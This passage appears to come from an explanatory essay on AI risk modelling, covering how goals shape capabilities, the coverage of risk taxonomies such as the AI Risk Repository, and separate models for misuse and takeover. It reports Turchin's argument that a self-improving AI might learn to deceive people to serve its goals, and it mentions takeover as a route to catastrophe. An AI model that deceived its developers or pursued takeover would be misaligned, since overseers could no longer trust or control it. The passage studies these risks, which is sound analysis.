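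An AI's goals can also influence which dangerous capabilities it gains. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that a self-improving AI would concentrate on the skills that its goals require. A system that makes paper clips would improve its engineering and neglect poetry. It might also learn to deceive people if this helped it make more paper clips, even if its developers had not planned for it to do so.

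Goals are therefore not much easier to leave out just because they result from selection. Capability also results from selection, since developers keep the changes that raise test scores, and nobody suggests leaving it out for that reason. The main practical difference is that testers can measure many capabilities fairly well but have no reliable way to measure goals. If they learned to predict a system's goals from its training, a separate factor for goals would add little. Until then, a risk model without goals can estimate the average risk from a training method but can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one that passes the same tests.

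### What would a complete account look like?

A classification can easily cover every case by including an "other" category, but that category explains very little. The scheme used by Slattery and colleagues has three questions with three possible answers each, including "other", so every risk described in enough detail fits one of its 27 combinations. On the question of who causes the risk, 21% of the risks are classified as "other". Some of these come from the interaction between people and AI, which the researchers say existing classifications rarely explain.

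An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compared documents against a list of 24 kinds of risk. The average document mentioned eight of them, and the most thorough mentioned 19. A safety team that relied on a single published list would therefore probably miss several kinds of risk that other researchers had already described.

A longer list of risks isn't necessarily more complete. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that its database of AI risks grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. This growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became or how many new risks researchers discovered. Different frameworks often describe the same risk in different words. They also use one word for different risks, such as "privacy" for both a model that leaks its training data and a government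 that spies on its citizens.

Some lists of risks are incomplete on purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger left out some of the ways in which narrow AI could cause a catastrophe because they didn't want to give terrorists ideas. Lists also can't include dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

A model with a few factors can explain why a faster laboratory becomes more dangerous if its checks take as long as before, and it can predict that quicker checks would help. A list that includes "insufficient time for safety" can't show how much time is enough. But each new factor makes a model harder to use. If each factor is only high or low, three factors give eight combinations to study, and adding aims, misuse, access, interaction and vulnerability raises the number to 256.

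*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates the causes of harm from what amplifies them, which helps keep a complete account manageable. The causes are misuse, misalignment and the effects of AI on society as a whole. Amplifiers, such as races between companies, make all of these more likely or more severe. Fast change and weak control over changes look more like amplifiers than causes. A laboratory can update its model every hour without harming anyone, but if the model is misaligned or someone is misusing it, rapid updates leave less time to notice.

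Sienicki and Sienicki suggest modeling each route to catastrophe separately instead of using a single equation for all of them. A model of misuse would include the number of malicious users and could leave out the AI's own goals, while a model of takeover would do the reverse. Each model can then stay small enough to explain something. The models are hard to combine, though, because a race between companies can make several routes more likely at once.
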